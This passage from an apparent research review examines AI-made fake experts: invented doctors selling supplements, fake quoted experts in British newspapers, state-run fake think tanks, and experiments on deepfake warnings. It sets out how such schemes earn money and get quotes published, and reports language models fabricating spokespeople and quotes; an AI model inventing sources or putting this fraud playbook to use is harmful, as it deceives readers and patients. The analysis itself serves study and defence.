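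Real people may copy each other less than this model predicts. *Don't Panic Yet* (2025), a review of generative AI's role in elections, cites research in which people favoured their own beliefs over what others told them, even when they had no reason to trust themselves more. That would make cascades rarer, though such people also ignore good advice.

### Apparent experts among vaccine opponents

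Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter*, studied claimed experts in a real network. They collected over 4.2 million posts about Covid vaccines from April 2021 and linked two accounts if at least two of the same people had retweeted each of them ten times or more. Most of the 7,720 accounts in the resulting network belonged to two large communities, one favourable to the vaccines and one hostile.

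A researcher then read the profiles and marked people as "perceived experts" if their name or description included a biomedical credential, such as "MD" or "retired nurse". Nobody checked whether the credentials were real. The researchers also counted possible parodies such as "Dr Evil", because they expected people to judge profiles by rules of thumb without investigating them.

Perceived experts made up 9.8% of the individual users with English profiles in the antivaccine community (185 people) and 17.2% in the provaccine community. In the antivaccine community, perceived experts were about as likely as other users to have linked to an unreliable site (30% and 31%), but they shared academic research more often. They also made up 20% of the 50 most central accounts on two measures, about twice their share of the community.

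Perceived experts might have been central because they posted more, rather than because their credentials made them influential, so Harris and colleagues matched each one with three users who had no credential but were similar in followers, number of posts, account age and several other respects. In the antivaccine community, perceived experts got 1.43 times as many retweets on their median post as would be expected without a credential, based on the matched users (95% interval 1.02 to 1.99), so the true effect could be tiny or quite large. Median likes showed no clear difference, but perceived experts scored higher on a measure of how many of a user's posts became popular, for both likes and retweets. The advantage wasn't clearly larger in one community than in the other.

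People with medical training may also write more convincing posts, which this kind of matching can't rule out. On the other hand, if a title helped someone gain followers, comparing them with users who had as many followers hides part of the title's effect. Retweets also show only that a post spread, not that it changed anyone's mind about a vaccine.

Some of these people were presumably real health professionals, since surveys find that a minority of medical staff and students doubt vaccines, but the study can't show how many. Checking licences would not expose the real ones, and a verified badge would make them look more authoritative. The United States has roughly a million doctors, so if 99% accept a medical consensus, about 10,000 reject it. Someone who follows 30 of those could easily conclude that the profession is split. On Twitter, nearly a third of the perceived experts in the two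 communities were in the antivaccine one, although surveys had found broad support for the vaccines among medical providers.

Any experts who weren't real got their extra retweets by typing a couple of letters into their profiles, which didn't require AI. Vaccine opponents in 2021 had plenty of experts who agreed with them, whether or not they were all real.

### The case that demand is the limit

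If false authority was already plentiful, making more of it might change little. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded*, argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation were overblown and that the evidence pointed to modest effects at best. They wrote within about a year of ChatGPT's release, so this was mostly a forecast. It rests on six premises:

1. False content was already cheap to make and easy to find, and much of it goes unnoticed.
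2. The people who consume most of it are a small group who seek it out, often because they distrust institutions or are strong partisans.
3. Attention is finite, so producing more content doesn't mean that people see more of it.
4. Lack of polish isn't what holds false content back. Photoshop has existed for decades, yet people who spread falsehoods often just use a real picture with a false caption.
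5. Tailoring a message to each person has small effects, and reaching people costs more than writing to them.
6. AI also helps reliable sources, which most people see far more of.

Simon and colleagues estimate that, because reliable content is so much more common, AI would have to increase the appeal of false content 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable content to shift the overall balance toward false content. Suppose someone sees 50 reliable items for every false one. Doubling the false items adds one, which a 2% increase in reliable items would offset. But this works only if the items are interchangeable, and another accurate weather report doesn't make up for another false claim about chemotherapy.

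Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) make a related argument about politics in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*. They expect most people to keep consuming relatively little political news, and public opinion to remain difficult to change durably and at scale. They expect AI to have larger effects on producers, since it lets groups with few resources do work they couldn't do before, and on countries where the state controls how AI develops.

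### How the forecast has held up

The 2024 elections mostly went as Simon and colleagues would have expected. *Don't Panic Yet*, a follow-up to their argument, reports that the Alan Turing Institute found 16 viral cases of AI-enabled disinformation or deepfakes in the British general election, and 11 in the EU and French elections combined. In India, AI-made content accounted for about 1% of 1,858 viral WhatsApp messages. These counts leave out fakes that researchers didn't recognise, and the tools have improved a great deal since.

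The supply of AI-made content has grown. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that by August 2026 about one in four web pages that a crawler could reach contained text that AI had written or edited. The share varies widely between sites. *Machines in the Crowd* (2025) cites earlier estimates of about 40% for articles on Medium and Quora, but only 2.5% for Reddit posts. Most of this text may be accurate, and much of it may have no readers.

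Fact-checkers' records are a little closer to what people see, because fact-checkers tend to pick claims that are spreading. The European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) collects figures from fact-checking organisations in the EU and Norway. AI-made or AI-altered content was the subject of 12% of their articles in October 2025 (*AI-generated disinformation hits a new record in October*, 2025) and 16% in December (*AI-generated disinformation is on the rise*, 2026). The share was about 11% in May 2026 and 15% in June, or 210 of 1,361 articles (*FIFA World Cup 2026*, 2026). EDMO attributes the rise in June partly to fake videos of football fans. AI is now a routine part of false content in Europe, but about 85% of the fact-checks in June concerned something else, and AI's share hasn't climbed steadily.

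The premise about attention looks weaker. *AI Slop and the Information Ecosystem* (Weedon, François and Ponak, 2026) describes a 17-year-old in Burkina Faso who made AI videos on his phone of whales falling from the sky and lions loose in Paris, looking for something that would catch on. By its account, his invented report of a coup in France then drew over 12 million views on Facebook and earned him €7. Total attention may be fixed, but when videos are easy to make, one person can try many more times. If each video has a one in 10,000 chance of going viral, someone who makes ten has a 0.1% chance of a hit, and someone who makes a thousand has a 9.5% chance. If everybody does this, the odds per video will fall, but a larger share of viral videos will come from people who make them in bulk.

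People also see false content without looking for it. Weedon and colleagues report that the journalist Jean-Marc Manach found more than 8,300 AI-generated fake news sites in French, whose owners earn advertising money by getting stories into Google Discover, a feed of suggested articles on phones. Discover promoted invented stories to millions of people, including one that French banknotes would cease to exist. The decline of Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made video, fits this pattern too. Its users fell from about a million to under 500,000 before OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. People didn't much want a feed of only AI videos, but they watch such videos when a platform mixes them with other content.

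Mass production doesn't seem to make false content less convincing. PsyPost's *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* describes a study of a propaganda site that published many more articles once it started using AI. Readers found the articles as persuasive, and the site as credible, as before. This supports the view that AI relaxes limits on production, but it doesn't show whether more people came to read the site.

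The argument is weakest on sources. *Don't Panic Yet* reasonably argues that people care more about where a video comes from than how good it looks, and concludes that AI can hardly make a source seem more trustworthy. That is true of a stranger who posts a sharper video under his own name, but not of someone who posts an AI-generated video of Sanjay Gupta, because the AI supplies the trusted source along with the message. An invented doctor is an intermediate case, since he has no reputation of his own but benefits from the reputation of doctors in general.

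### Why health and money might be different

Most of the evidence for the demand argument comes from politics, where people have long-standing loyalties and constantly hear from both sides. By contrast, someone who has just learned they have cancer, or who has a pension to invest, may have no view on the question that matters to them, and may act on a single claim they find. Some topics also have little information available, such as a supplement that went on sale last week. *Don't Panic Yet* concedes that AI-made content could have more effect in these "data voids", but questions why it would do better there than other content.

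As false content grows, someone who wants the truth can become more likely to read it, even if her demand never changes. Suppose she searches for a remedy and reads five results, and the search engine removes 90% of the false pages. If 10% of all pages on the subject are false before filtering, she has about a 5% chance of reading at least one false page. If that share rises to 25%, her chance almost triples, to about 15%.

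The best data on exposure to bad health information don't fit this story well. Lyons, King and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to low-credibility online health content is limited*, combined a survey of 1,059 American adults with records of the websites and YouTube videos they visited over about four weeks. Only 13% visited any low-credibility health sites, which received about 3% of all visits to health pages. The most exposed tenth of users accounted for 77% of the exposure. People mostly reached these sites from other low-credibility sites, not from search engines or social media. Most of the exposure therefore seems to come from a small group of habitual visitors rather than from worried patients who clicked on the wrong result.

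But Lyons and colleagues collected their data in late 2023, before convincing AI video was common. About 10% of the health videos people watched on YouTube were low-credibility, roughly three times the share for websites. The study didn't measure what people saw in their Facebook or TikTok feeds, where someone might come across Dr Gómez. Harvard Health's *Many older adults get health information from self-defined experts online* cites a 2026 survey suggesting that half of Americans under 50, and 35% of older ones, get health information from influencers or podcasters, most of whom aren't health professionals. Many of these influencers and podcasters may give good advice, but the survey suggests that demand for health advice from claimed experts extends far beyond the few people who seek out dubious websites.

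Exposure was also higher among people over 60 and among people with false beliefs about what causes cancer. Those beliefs may have led people to the sites or come from them. Either way, the small size of the exposed group is little comfort if it includes many of the people who have to decide on treatment.

Older people might avoid AI-made advice if they could recognise it. MLO's *Most older adults don't trust AI-generated health information* reports a poll in which 74% of people over 50 said they would have little or no trust in AI-generated health information. But they often have no way to know that AI made what they are reading or watching. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) found that 177 of 500 social media posts were wholly or partly AI-made or manipulated. The researchers picked the posts by keyword, so this isn't an estimate for social media as a whole. In their larger collection, an average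 of only 9% of the posts found by searching for risky topics carried an AI label.

Fraud can also succeed with far fewer believers than politics requires. If one in a thousand of the 19,000 views of Dr Gómez's video led to the sale of a €50 supplement, the seller would take €950 from 19 buyers for a video that cost almost nothing to make. That would pay for the next video, and one of the buyers could be a patient who gives up chemotherapy. An effect on one viewer in a thousand would be too small for most surveys to detect and would decide few elections.

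## Documented cases of AI-made experts in news, research and health videos

Many people who invent experts can make money even if no member of the public believes those experts, because they want a link from a newspaper or a payment for views. Someone who sells supplements through a fake doctor, however, needs at least a few viewers to believe the doctor. The cases that journalists and researchers have documented show fairly clearly how the business of inventing experts works, but they are less useful for judging how big it is or how much of it depends on AI.

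### How Barbara Santini got into the papers

British newspapers and websites quoted Barbara Santini dozens of times as a psychologist or psychiatrist. In *Virtual reality* (2025), an investigation for the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, Waugh found that she doesn't exist. Her main traces online were profiles connected with a sex-toy website and sellers of CBD, a cannabis extract.

The motive was to rank higher in Google's search results. *Journalists are adding extra checks to keep ahead of the fake experts* (Waugh, 2025) explains that Google judges websites partly on experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust, so a site can rank higher if a named expert writes for it. Emma-Elizabeth Byrne, a publishing director who gave a conference talk on faking such experts, told Waugh that a flower shop can easily find a real person to write for it, but a casino can't.

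The next step was to get Santini into the news. Reporters who need a comment in a hurry post requests on services such as ResponseSource and Qwoted, and a PR person working for the sex shop and the CBD sellers replied with quotes attributed to her. If a reporter used one, the business might get a mention or a link, and Google gives a lot of weight to links from newspapers. Each published quote also made Santini look more genuine to the next reporter who searched for her name.

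A former employee of the shop, Peaches and Screams, told Waugh that staff knew some of its experts were fictional. One was a Dr Charlotte Cremers, whom *Metro* had quoted about having too much sex. The former employee said Santini was never available for calls or meetings and sent everything by email or WhatsApp. When Waugh contacted her on WhatsApp, he received a threat of legal action in reply, but two months after his first story no lawyers had contacted him.

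This is good evidence that somebody made Santini up, but the evidence that AI wrote her quotes is weaker. Tobitt (2026), in *AI in journalism*, a running list of scandals, points to how quickly many of these experts answer. In 2010, anyone with an email address and a borrowed photo could have invented a psychologist, but they would have had to write her comments themselves. A chatbot can produce comments on any subject within a minute of a reporter's request. The freelance journalist Rosie Taylor once received three nearly identical replies at the same moment, with identical headshots. When she asked for experts on car hire, the respondents included a lighting business.

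Google responded to Waugh's reports by telling its quality raters to mark down sites with fake author profiles. Byrne thought this would tempt more people to create fake profiles, since it confirmed that profiles matter. Fake experts kept appearing. Tobitt reports that by September 2026, outlets including *Forbes*, *Vice* and *Glamour* had quoted "Dr Eleni Nicolaou" more than 30 times in a few months. Nicolaou, an apparently fake art therapist, spoke for a company that sells paint-by-numbers kits.

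### How common are they in newspapers?

Press Gazette compiled a dossier of more than 100 articles, some in the *Telegraph* and the *Independent*, that relied on apparently fake experts. *Named* (Waugh, 2026) later identified more than 50 experts who don't seem to exist and who had featured over 1,000 times in newspapers, magazines and websites. Waugh left out real people who claim knowledge they lack.

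A few companies account for much of this. MyJobQuote, a website for finding tradespeople, and two related firms put forward more than 20 fake experts on subjects from gardening to interior design. Waugh traced more than 500 stories to MyJobQuote's press releases. The experts had no LinkedIn or other social media profiles and offered no way to book their services, which is unusual for professionals seeking publicity.

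This list includes only reported cases, so it can't show what share of quoted experts are fake. Waugh and Ponsford (2026) came closer in *Faces of fakery* by sampling 50 recent articles that contained phrases such as "expert warns" from each of five newspapers (the *Sun*, *Mirror*, *Daily Mail*, *Daily Express* and *Daily Star*). By their updated count, the 250 articles included 24 experts who didn't exist, couldn't be traced or weren't named.

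That is about one for every ten articles, but the rate for British news as a whole is probably much lower. Waugh and Ponsford chose these five papers because all had published fakes before, and the search phrases are typical of articles based on press releases. The category is also broad, and includes an unnamed "pilot" with tips on when to book a flight, who may or may not be a real person. Jessie Chambers, a widely published travel writer, is a clearer case, because the company she supposedly worked for admitted that she was "an editorial byline and representative voice" for its staff. Waugh and Ponsford removed a relationships commentator from their list of questionable experts after the dating website she speaks for defended her experience.

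NeoMam, a PR agency that helped with the sample, couldn't verify one in three of the experts quoted in tabloid articles based on press releases, a much higher figure. It used similar search phrases and also took at least 50 articles per paper, so most of the gap probably comes from its definition of "untraceable". The term covered experts its researchers couldn't find through their company, their trade or social media, as well as real people with no evidence of the claimed expertise. A marketing manager who gives gardening tips under her own name could therefore count as untraceable.

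Waugh and Ponsford's count of 24 invented, untraceable or unnamed experts leaves out real people with doubtful expertise, though they came across many. These included an e-commerce specialist at a carpet company who gave advice on pest control, and a widely quoted "gut health expert" who seems to be a businessman with an online shop. If a third of the experts in their sample were untraceable by NeoMam's definition, and each article quoted one expert, that would be about 83 people. Subtracting the 24 would leave about 59 real people with doubtful expertise, so a tabloid reader would be more than twice as likely to come across one of them as one of the 24.

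The risk to readers also depends on the subject. NeoMam couldn't verify more than half of the home improvement experts, but only 15% of those in the finance sections. Most bad advice about cleaning a patio does little damage, but Waugh found that MyJobQuote's experts had also advised people on gas safety, where a mistake can kill.

### Fake people and AI text

None of these figures is a count of AI-made experts. A real person can use AI to write a quote, so evidence of AI writing doesn't prove that the person quoted is invented. Waugh and Ponsford used Pangram, a program that estimates whether AI wrote a text, and Identifai, which does something similar for pictures. Pangram flagged the articles, and Identifai flagged the photograph of Esme Gelder, a perfume expert in a story that the *Sun* later deleted. But Pangram also rated a *Wall Street Journal* column by Stanley Druckenmiller as 100%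 AI. Druckenmiller, a real hedge fund billionaire who knows about the bond market, confirmed that he had used AI.

In 2023, *Sports Illustrated* published product reviews under invented names with AI-generated faces. The company that supplied the reviews said humans had written them all, but two sources told the website Futurism that AI had written some.

Waugh told NeoMam that he first saw fake experts as an AI problem, but now thinks much of the fault lies with newsrooms that print this material uncritically and expect ten stories a day from junior staff. The timing supports him, because by early 2026 MyJobQuote and its sister site had been sending out fake experts' advice for about four years, which would mean they started before ChatGPT came out. NeoMam's managing director says PR agencies had also long been writing comments for real experts to put their names to.

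Some fake experts may be created by accident. A language model writing a news story about online privacy can make up a spokesperson without anyone asking for one. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five invented EFF employees as experts within two months. After EFF tried to contact the site, it published another article quoting an EFF executive director who doesn't exist. A reader who looked up EFF would have found a real and reputable organisation. EFF didn't establish that AI wrote the stories. In 2026, the Danish newspaper *Berlingske* suspended a journalist after an AI tool fabricated quotes and sources for an article.

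### The many careers of Elena Vasquez

One of the five invented EFF employees was called Sarah Chen, a name that language models often give to fictional experts. In *The Ghost Couple*, a preprint posted in June, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) asked several companies' models 30 times each for a fictional expert, such as a marine biologist. A May 2025 version of Anthropic's Claude used the name Elena Vasquez in about two-thirds of its answers, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used Aris Thorne in 93%.

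When Brzozowski and Chung asked nine versions of Claude for two experts, 26 of the 270 answers paired Vasquez with Marcus Chen. The pair would have appeared about 13 times if each version had picked the two names independently at the rates in the paper. Finding both names on one web page is therefore stronger evidence that AI wrote the page than finding either alone.

Brzozowski and Chung then searched the web for the names. On a once genuine site about volcanoes, they found claims that Dr Vasquez had spent three months on the rim of Nyiragongo and that Dr Chen had studied eleven eruptions. A clinic's website listed a Vasquez among its therapists and used stock photos as their portraits. 404 Media's *The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* reports that a company sold AI-generated medical research as human work and named Elena Vasquez as its founder. In January 2026, after US Border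 Patrol agents killed a nurse named Alex Pretti, a false rumour spread on Facebook that his employer had fired him for misconduct. The rumour cited an "executive director Dr. Elena Vasquez" as its source.

Real people also have these names, so a name alone proves little. Brzozowski and Chung searched for a person with that name in the stated field at the stated institution. They found nobody in the cases they describe, but acknowledge that they may have misclassified a few real researchers.

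Brzozowski and Chung made their largest find by searching for journals instead of the names. They searched Zenodo, an archive run by CERN, the European physics laboratory, where anyone with a free account can upload a paper and receive a DOI, the permanent identifier that academic databases rely on. They found 1,655 papers attributed to two journals that appear in no official register. Elena Vasquez was the most frequent author. The papers were dated 2020 to 2023, but Zenodo had registered 99% of them in March and April 2026. Whoever uploaded them had backdated them, and the rate of about 25 a day suggests an automated process.

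The false dates are strong evidence of deceit, whether a person or an AI wrote the papers. The evidence linking them to AI is weaker, because Vasquez appears on only 77 of the 1,655 papers and none of the other most frequent authors has a name that the tested models favoured. Nobody has shown who uploaded the papers or why. The papers may have had few readers so far. In May 2026 the academic search engine Semantic Scholar listed none of them, and Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that real papers had cited them.

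Unlike the newspaper investigations, their data from ResearchGate, a networking site for scientists, allow a comparison over time. They counted the pages each month on which surnames that language models overuse appeared together, and those on which ordinary surnames such as Liu and Fletcher did. The ordinary combinations stayed between 2 and 11 pages a month from 2024 to 2026. The overused ones started at a similar level, began to climb steeply in December 2025 and reached 62 in April 2026. Both counts came from Google searches in the same session, so better indexing of recent pages can't easily explain the difference.

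This method will become less useful as models change. The name Elena Vasquez appeared in 66% of answers from the Claude model of May 2025, but in only 6% from a 2026 successor. If fewer experts named Vasquez appear in future, that could mean there are fewer fake papers, or only that newer models generate other names.

### Invented doctors and borrowed ones

Dr Alejandro Gómez, who promotes fruits said to starve cancer, is one of many AI-made experts. Maldita.es found 232 Facebook profiles and pages, in English and Spanish, that mass-produce supposed health advice with AI and together have more than 81.5 million followers. About 84 of them (36.2%) published videos in which AI-generated characters posed as doctors, while others used grandparents or healers. Maldita.es identified 37 accounts that presented themselves as doctors. One of these, "Dra Barbara", had a profile picture labelled "Dr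 K. Smith".

The follower total is also hard to interpret. One person may follow several of these accounts and be counted each time, and some followers may be fake accounts that the owners paid for. Real followers may not watch the videos or believe them. The accounts' content is easier to judge. All 29 of the Spanish-language doctors had spread misinformation about illnesses, and 41% had made unsupported claims about cancer, such as that coffee stops it.

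*Classifying Physician Deepfakes* (Athni, 2026) sorts fake doctors into types. For a patient checking a video, the most important question is whether someone invented the doctor or copied a real one, because a medical register exposes only invented doctors. If the doctor is a copy, finding the real doctor's licence may make the patient trust the video more.

Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) describes AI-generated videos that impersonate real doctors. The fact-checkers searched TikTok for "doctor advice", followed the app's suggestions of similar accounts, and within a few hours found 18 accounts with videos of AI-generated doctors. Some videos impersonated the weight loss doctor Garth Davis, and others the orthopaedic surgeons Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, who present the podcast *Talking With Docs*. In one, a fake Weening recommended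 turmeric for high blood sugar. Most of the accounts had several hundred thousand followers, and two videos from one of them had more than 14 million views. TikTok said it removed the accounts that broke its rules on impersonation after Science Feedback reported them.

Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, found eight videos on one account in which Duncan Selbie, the former head of Public Health England, seemed to talk about the menopause. Selbie doesn't use social media and hadn't seen them. Full Fact's *How academics are being deepfaked on TikTok and Instagram to promote supplements* also quotes an academic who worried that even people who knew him could have been taken in. Full Fact didn't check the health claims.

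Investigators can usually prove that a video impersonates a real expert more easily than they can prove that an expert is invented, because they can ask the real person. The hosts of *Talking With Docs* had already warned their followers about fake videos, which is better evidence than the score from Hive, the AI-detection tool that Science Feedback used. There is no real Dr Gómez to ask, so proving that he is invented means searching everywhere a doctor would normally leave a trace. Some cases fall between the two, such as the French YouTube channels that Science Feedback had found earlier, which were run by fake medical professionals and sometimes used real doctors' names.

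### Where the money comes from

Fake experts can earn money in at least four ways, and only one of them requires ordinary people to believe what the expert says.

| Source of income | Who pays | What the operator needs | Does the public have to believe the expert? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supplements, guides and ebooks | Viewers | Some sales | Yes, a few buyers |
| Payments to creators | TikTok | 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in 30 days and videos of over a minute | No |
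| Selling the account | Another operator | A large following | No |
| Better search rankings | Customers of the promoted business | Mentions or links on trusted sites | No, but a journalist has to accept the quote |

The accounts Maldita.es found mostly sell things. Two of them, one in each language, sent followers to the same €29.59 supplement on Amazon, which supposedly "supports adaptability, energy and concentration". Most of the accounts Science Feedback found weren't openly selling anything. Science Feedback suspects they were after TikTok's payments or building a following to sell, since several had many times the required number of followers and the videos it analysed were long enough to qualify. That is a reasonable guess, but Science Feedback has no record of any payment. The payment scheme is open only to creators in certain countries, though people can fake their location.

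Fake journalists can also promote investments. *Four Financial Journalists Accused of Being Fake AI-Generated Puppets That Shill Crypto* (Dupré, 2026) reports on four apparently fake freelancers who promoted particular crypto coins in outlets including *Forbes* and *HuffPost*. People who already hold a coin profit if enough readers buy it, so this scheme does depend on readers believing the articles. Each victim can lose far more than the price of a supplement.

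The product prices are public, but figures for what the operators spend and earn are hard to find. A hypothetical example shows how few sales an account might need. If an account costs €200 a month to run, including someone's time, and the operator keeps €15 from each supplement, fourteen sales a month would cover the cost. The accounts in the Maldita.es investigation average about 350,000 followers each, so one buyer a month per 25,000 followers would be enough, or one per 12,500 real followers if half were fake. An account's staying in business is therefore almost no evidence of how many of its followers trust it.

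Verified losses are scarce too, partly because victims have little reason to come forward. People who waste €30 on a supplement seldom report it, and may feel better anyway. Delaying cancer treatment could do far more harm, but doctors would find it hard to trace the delay to one video. So far, the clearest harm is to other people, such as surgeons whose likenesses are used to sell turmeric and editors who have to take down articles.

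### Think tanks and journalists that governments invent

Governments and their contractors also create false experts, usually to spread a political message. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, from October 2026, describes two campaigns whose ChatGPT accounts the company had banned. In one, people who appeared to be in Russia ran a "Social Research Center" that claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the centre recruited local researchers who apparently did not know who employed them. These researchers wrote much of what the centre published, in good faith. The American tobacco companies had bought credibility in a similar way.

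The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents, some of which spread widely enough to prompt official denials. But according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), they mostly used it to write reports to their superiors, in which they sometimes took credit for things they hadn't done. They claimed to have posed as a Peruvian education authority and got schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. At least one such event took place, and a Polish member of the European Parliament responded by proposing an entry ban on Bandera's admirers.

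The second campaign, which seemed to come from Iran, relied more heavily on AI. Its operators created seven fake journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write their pitches to editors. Between July 2025 and October 2026, about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of these articles. Some didn't have to get past an editor, because one of the fake journalists posted in a section of *Daily Kos*, an American political site, where anybody can post without review. But *Middle East Monitor* published at least 21 articles by four of them. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that a few years ago an Iranian operation would have found it much harder to write English that such outlets accepted. This is one of the better arguments that AI made a difference, although it rests on his judgement rather than a comparison of acceptance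 rates.

The same operators also produced batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes or replies. OpenAI concluded that campaigns that placed stories in established outlets reached more people than those that used fake social media accounts.

Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described the International Burke Institute, a supposed "expert community" in Israel with an index of national sovereignty that favored Russia. On its website, the institute claimed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts. OpenAI checked 36 of the institute's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some credited to the wrong author. The institute credited one report on migration to an Australian professor of food science. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*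 adds that the site listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute.

The institute's creators used ChatGPT mostly to write social media posts that promoted the site, and few people saw them. They filled the site with expert work by copying it, which they could have done without generative AI.

OpenAI has better evidence of AI use than the other investigators do, because it can read what the operators typed instead of guessing from the style of a text. But it sees only the use of its own products, so its reports would miss a group that ran an open model on its own computers. It also chooses which cases to publish. OpenAI says the October campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age". NPR mentions one such earlier operation from 2020, two years before ChatGPT, in which Russians ran what looked like an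 independent news outlet.

### Why longer lists don't prove a trend

The number of known fake experts has risen quickly since 2023, but so has the number of people looking for them. Pressflow, a service that connects reporters with experts, told Waugh that it had rejected 25 of 37 new applicants because it doubted they were authentic. One was a nutritionist whose picture showed her behind a banana about three feet long. All 37 had signed up within a couple of hours after a colleague shared a link to the service on X, so they weren't typical applicants. Pressflow started only in late 2024, so it has no figures on how many fakes such services attracted before AI.

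Investigators are also more likely to catch crude fakes. Suppose there are 100 crude fakes and 100 careful ones, and investigators find 90 of the crude ones and 10 of the careful ones. Because most of the fakes they found were crude, they may conclude that fake experts are usually easy to spot. Byrne says the best profiles now have convincing LinkedIn pages and are almost undetectable. She has an interest in saying so, but if she is right, fake experts are both more common and more convincing than the published cases suggest.

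A fairer comparison would apply the same checks to articles from different years. Researchers could use NeoMam's method on 250 articles from each of 2015, 2020 and 2025, chosen at random from those that quote an expert. If 8% of the experts were untraceable in 2015 and 10% in 2025, AI probably changed little. A rise from 1% to 10% would be much harder to explain without AI. The researchers would have to allow for genuine experts from 2015 looking fake because fewer people had online profiles then and some old pages have disappeared.

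## Experiments with AI-generated experts

Only an experiment can show how a fake doctor's video affects people's beliefs, since view counts measure only its reach. Researchers would randomly assign people to watch a synthetic doctor, a real doctor or someone with no title make the same false, little-known medical claim, or to read it as text. They would then measure belief in the claim and, if it promoted a supplement, perhaps offer the supplement for sale. Very few published experiments come close to this design, and none seems to have measured whether viewers would buy from a fake doctor. Most of the evidence covers only one part of the problem, such as an AI-generated speaker with a medical title or a warning that a video is fake.

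### A fake witness who is a GP

The most informative test of a credential on an AI-generated speaker comes from Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026). In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, 1,250 people in the UK read about an invented hit-and-run accident. About 1,000 of them then watched a podcast clip, made with an AI video tool, in which a woman said she had seen a local politician driving the car. The rest saw no video.

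A voiceover introduced the woman to some participants as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local GP, and to others as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. Half of each group had first read a warning that the video was probably a deepfake and its content likely to be false. Everyone then rated the politician's guilt on a scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes", with "impossible to say" in the middle.

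The table shows how much guiltier each group thought the politician was, compared with people who saw no video, in standard deviations. These estimates are based on the paper's statistical tests and assume groups of equal size.

| How the voiceover introduced the witness | No warning | Warning | Reduction from the warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Respected GP | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Publicity-seeker with fraud convictions | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

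The video influenced all four groups. Among participants who received no warning, those told the witness was a GP rated the politician's guilt about 0.9 standard deviations higher than those told the witness was a fraudster. When participants were both warned and told the witness was a fraudster, the video still had about half the effect it had on unwarned participants who thought the witness was a GP.

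Spearing and colleagues had expected the warning to work better on the discredited witness, but it worked better on the GP. One reason may be that people already believed the fraudster less, so there was less belief for the warning to remove. The warning may also have made people doubt the credential, since someone who learns that a video is fake has reason to wonder whether Dr Patel exists. Warned participants found the voiceover less reliable than unwarned ones did, and they trusted it less when it praised the witness than when it attacked her.

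Participants relied more on the GP's accusation, but the introduction made no measurable difference to whether they thought her video was a deepfake. People seem to judge whether a video is real separately from whether to believe the person in it, so teaching them to look for signs of AI may do little to weaken the influence of a professional title.

The experiment has no witness with an ordinary reputation, so it can't show how much the GP's title helped and how much the fraud convictions hurt. The two witnesses also had different names. A medical degree doesn't help anyone recognise a driver, so the title indicated the witness's standing in the community rather than relevant expertise. A GP's title might have more influence on a question about cancer, or less if viewers found the claim absurd.

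Warned participants weren't necessarily irrational to keep some belief in the accusation, since they had been told only that the content was likely to be false. Suppose a viewer is 10% sure of the politician's guilt before watching the video and would be 70% sure afterward if she knew it was genuine. If she thinks there is a 25% chance that it is genuine, she should be 25% sure of his guilt, which is a quarter of the full increase. Participants who heard about the GP kept about two-thirds of the increase, which would make sense only if they thought the content was probably genuine despite the warning.

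### Believing the warning and the video

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) describes another experiment, in which the researchers asked participants whether they had believed the warning. They filmed an actor as John Carter, an invented local official who seems to admit on a hidden camera that he took a bribe. They made a deepfake by putting another actor's face on the recording. In a control version, the noise of a slot machine covered the confession.

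The table shows the percentage of participants in the second experiment who thought Carter was guilty and gave the video as a reason. In the control group, 10.4% did.

| Video | No warning | Warning that deepfakes exist | Warning that this video is a deepfake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real recording | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

Many people who accepted a warning that a video was a deepfake still used it as evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, the last about a vegan influencer who seems to confess to eating meat. In each, between 45% and 54% of the warned participants who said the video was a deepfake still cited its content to explain why they thought the person was guilty.

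This result may be less worrying than it sounds, because John Carter doesn't exist. Participants had to judge him within a story, and some may have treated the video as part of the plot, just as people call a film character a murderer even though they know the murder is staged. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. However, research on real politicians suggests that the effect isn't limited to fiction. According to PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are*, a study in the United States and the Netherlands found that deepfakes of Nancy Pelosi and the Dutch politician Sybrand Buma harmed their reputations even among viewers who realised the videos were fake.

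The general warning that deepfakes exist made participants less sure that Carter was guilty, even when the recording was real, but it didn't make them more likely to say that the video they had watched was a deepfake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against such warnings because they may make people distrust all videos. The warning may also have improved discernment. On a scale from −3 to 3, average belief in Carter's guilt fell by 1.41 points for the deepfake and by 0.69 for the real recording. But each group had only about 40 people, so the difference between the two drops could easily be due to chance.

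When the researchers falsely labelled the real recording a deepfake, the percentage of people who relied on it also fell, from 89.7% to 65.8%. Someone could therefore partly discredit a real doctor just by calling the doctor's videos fake, and a doctor filmed giving dangerous advice could use the same claim as an excuse.

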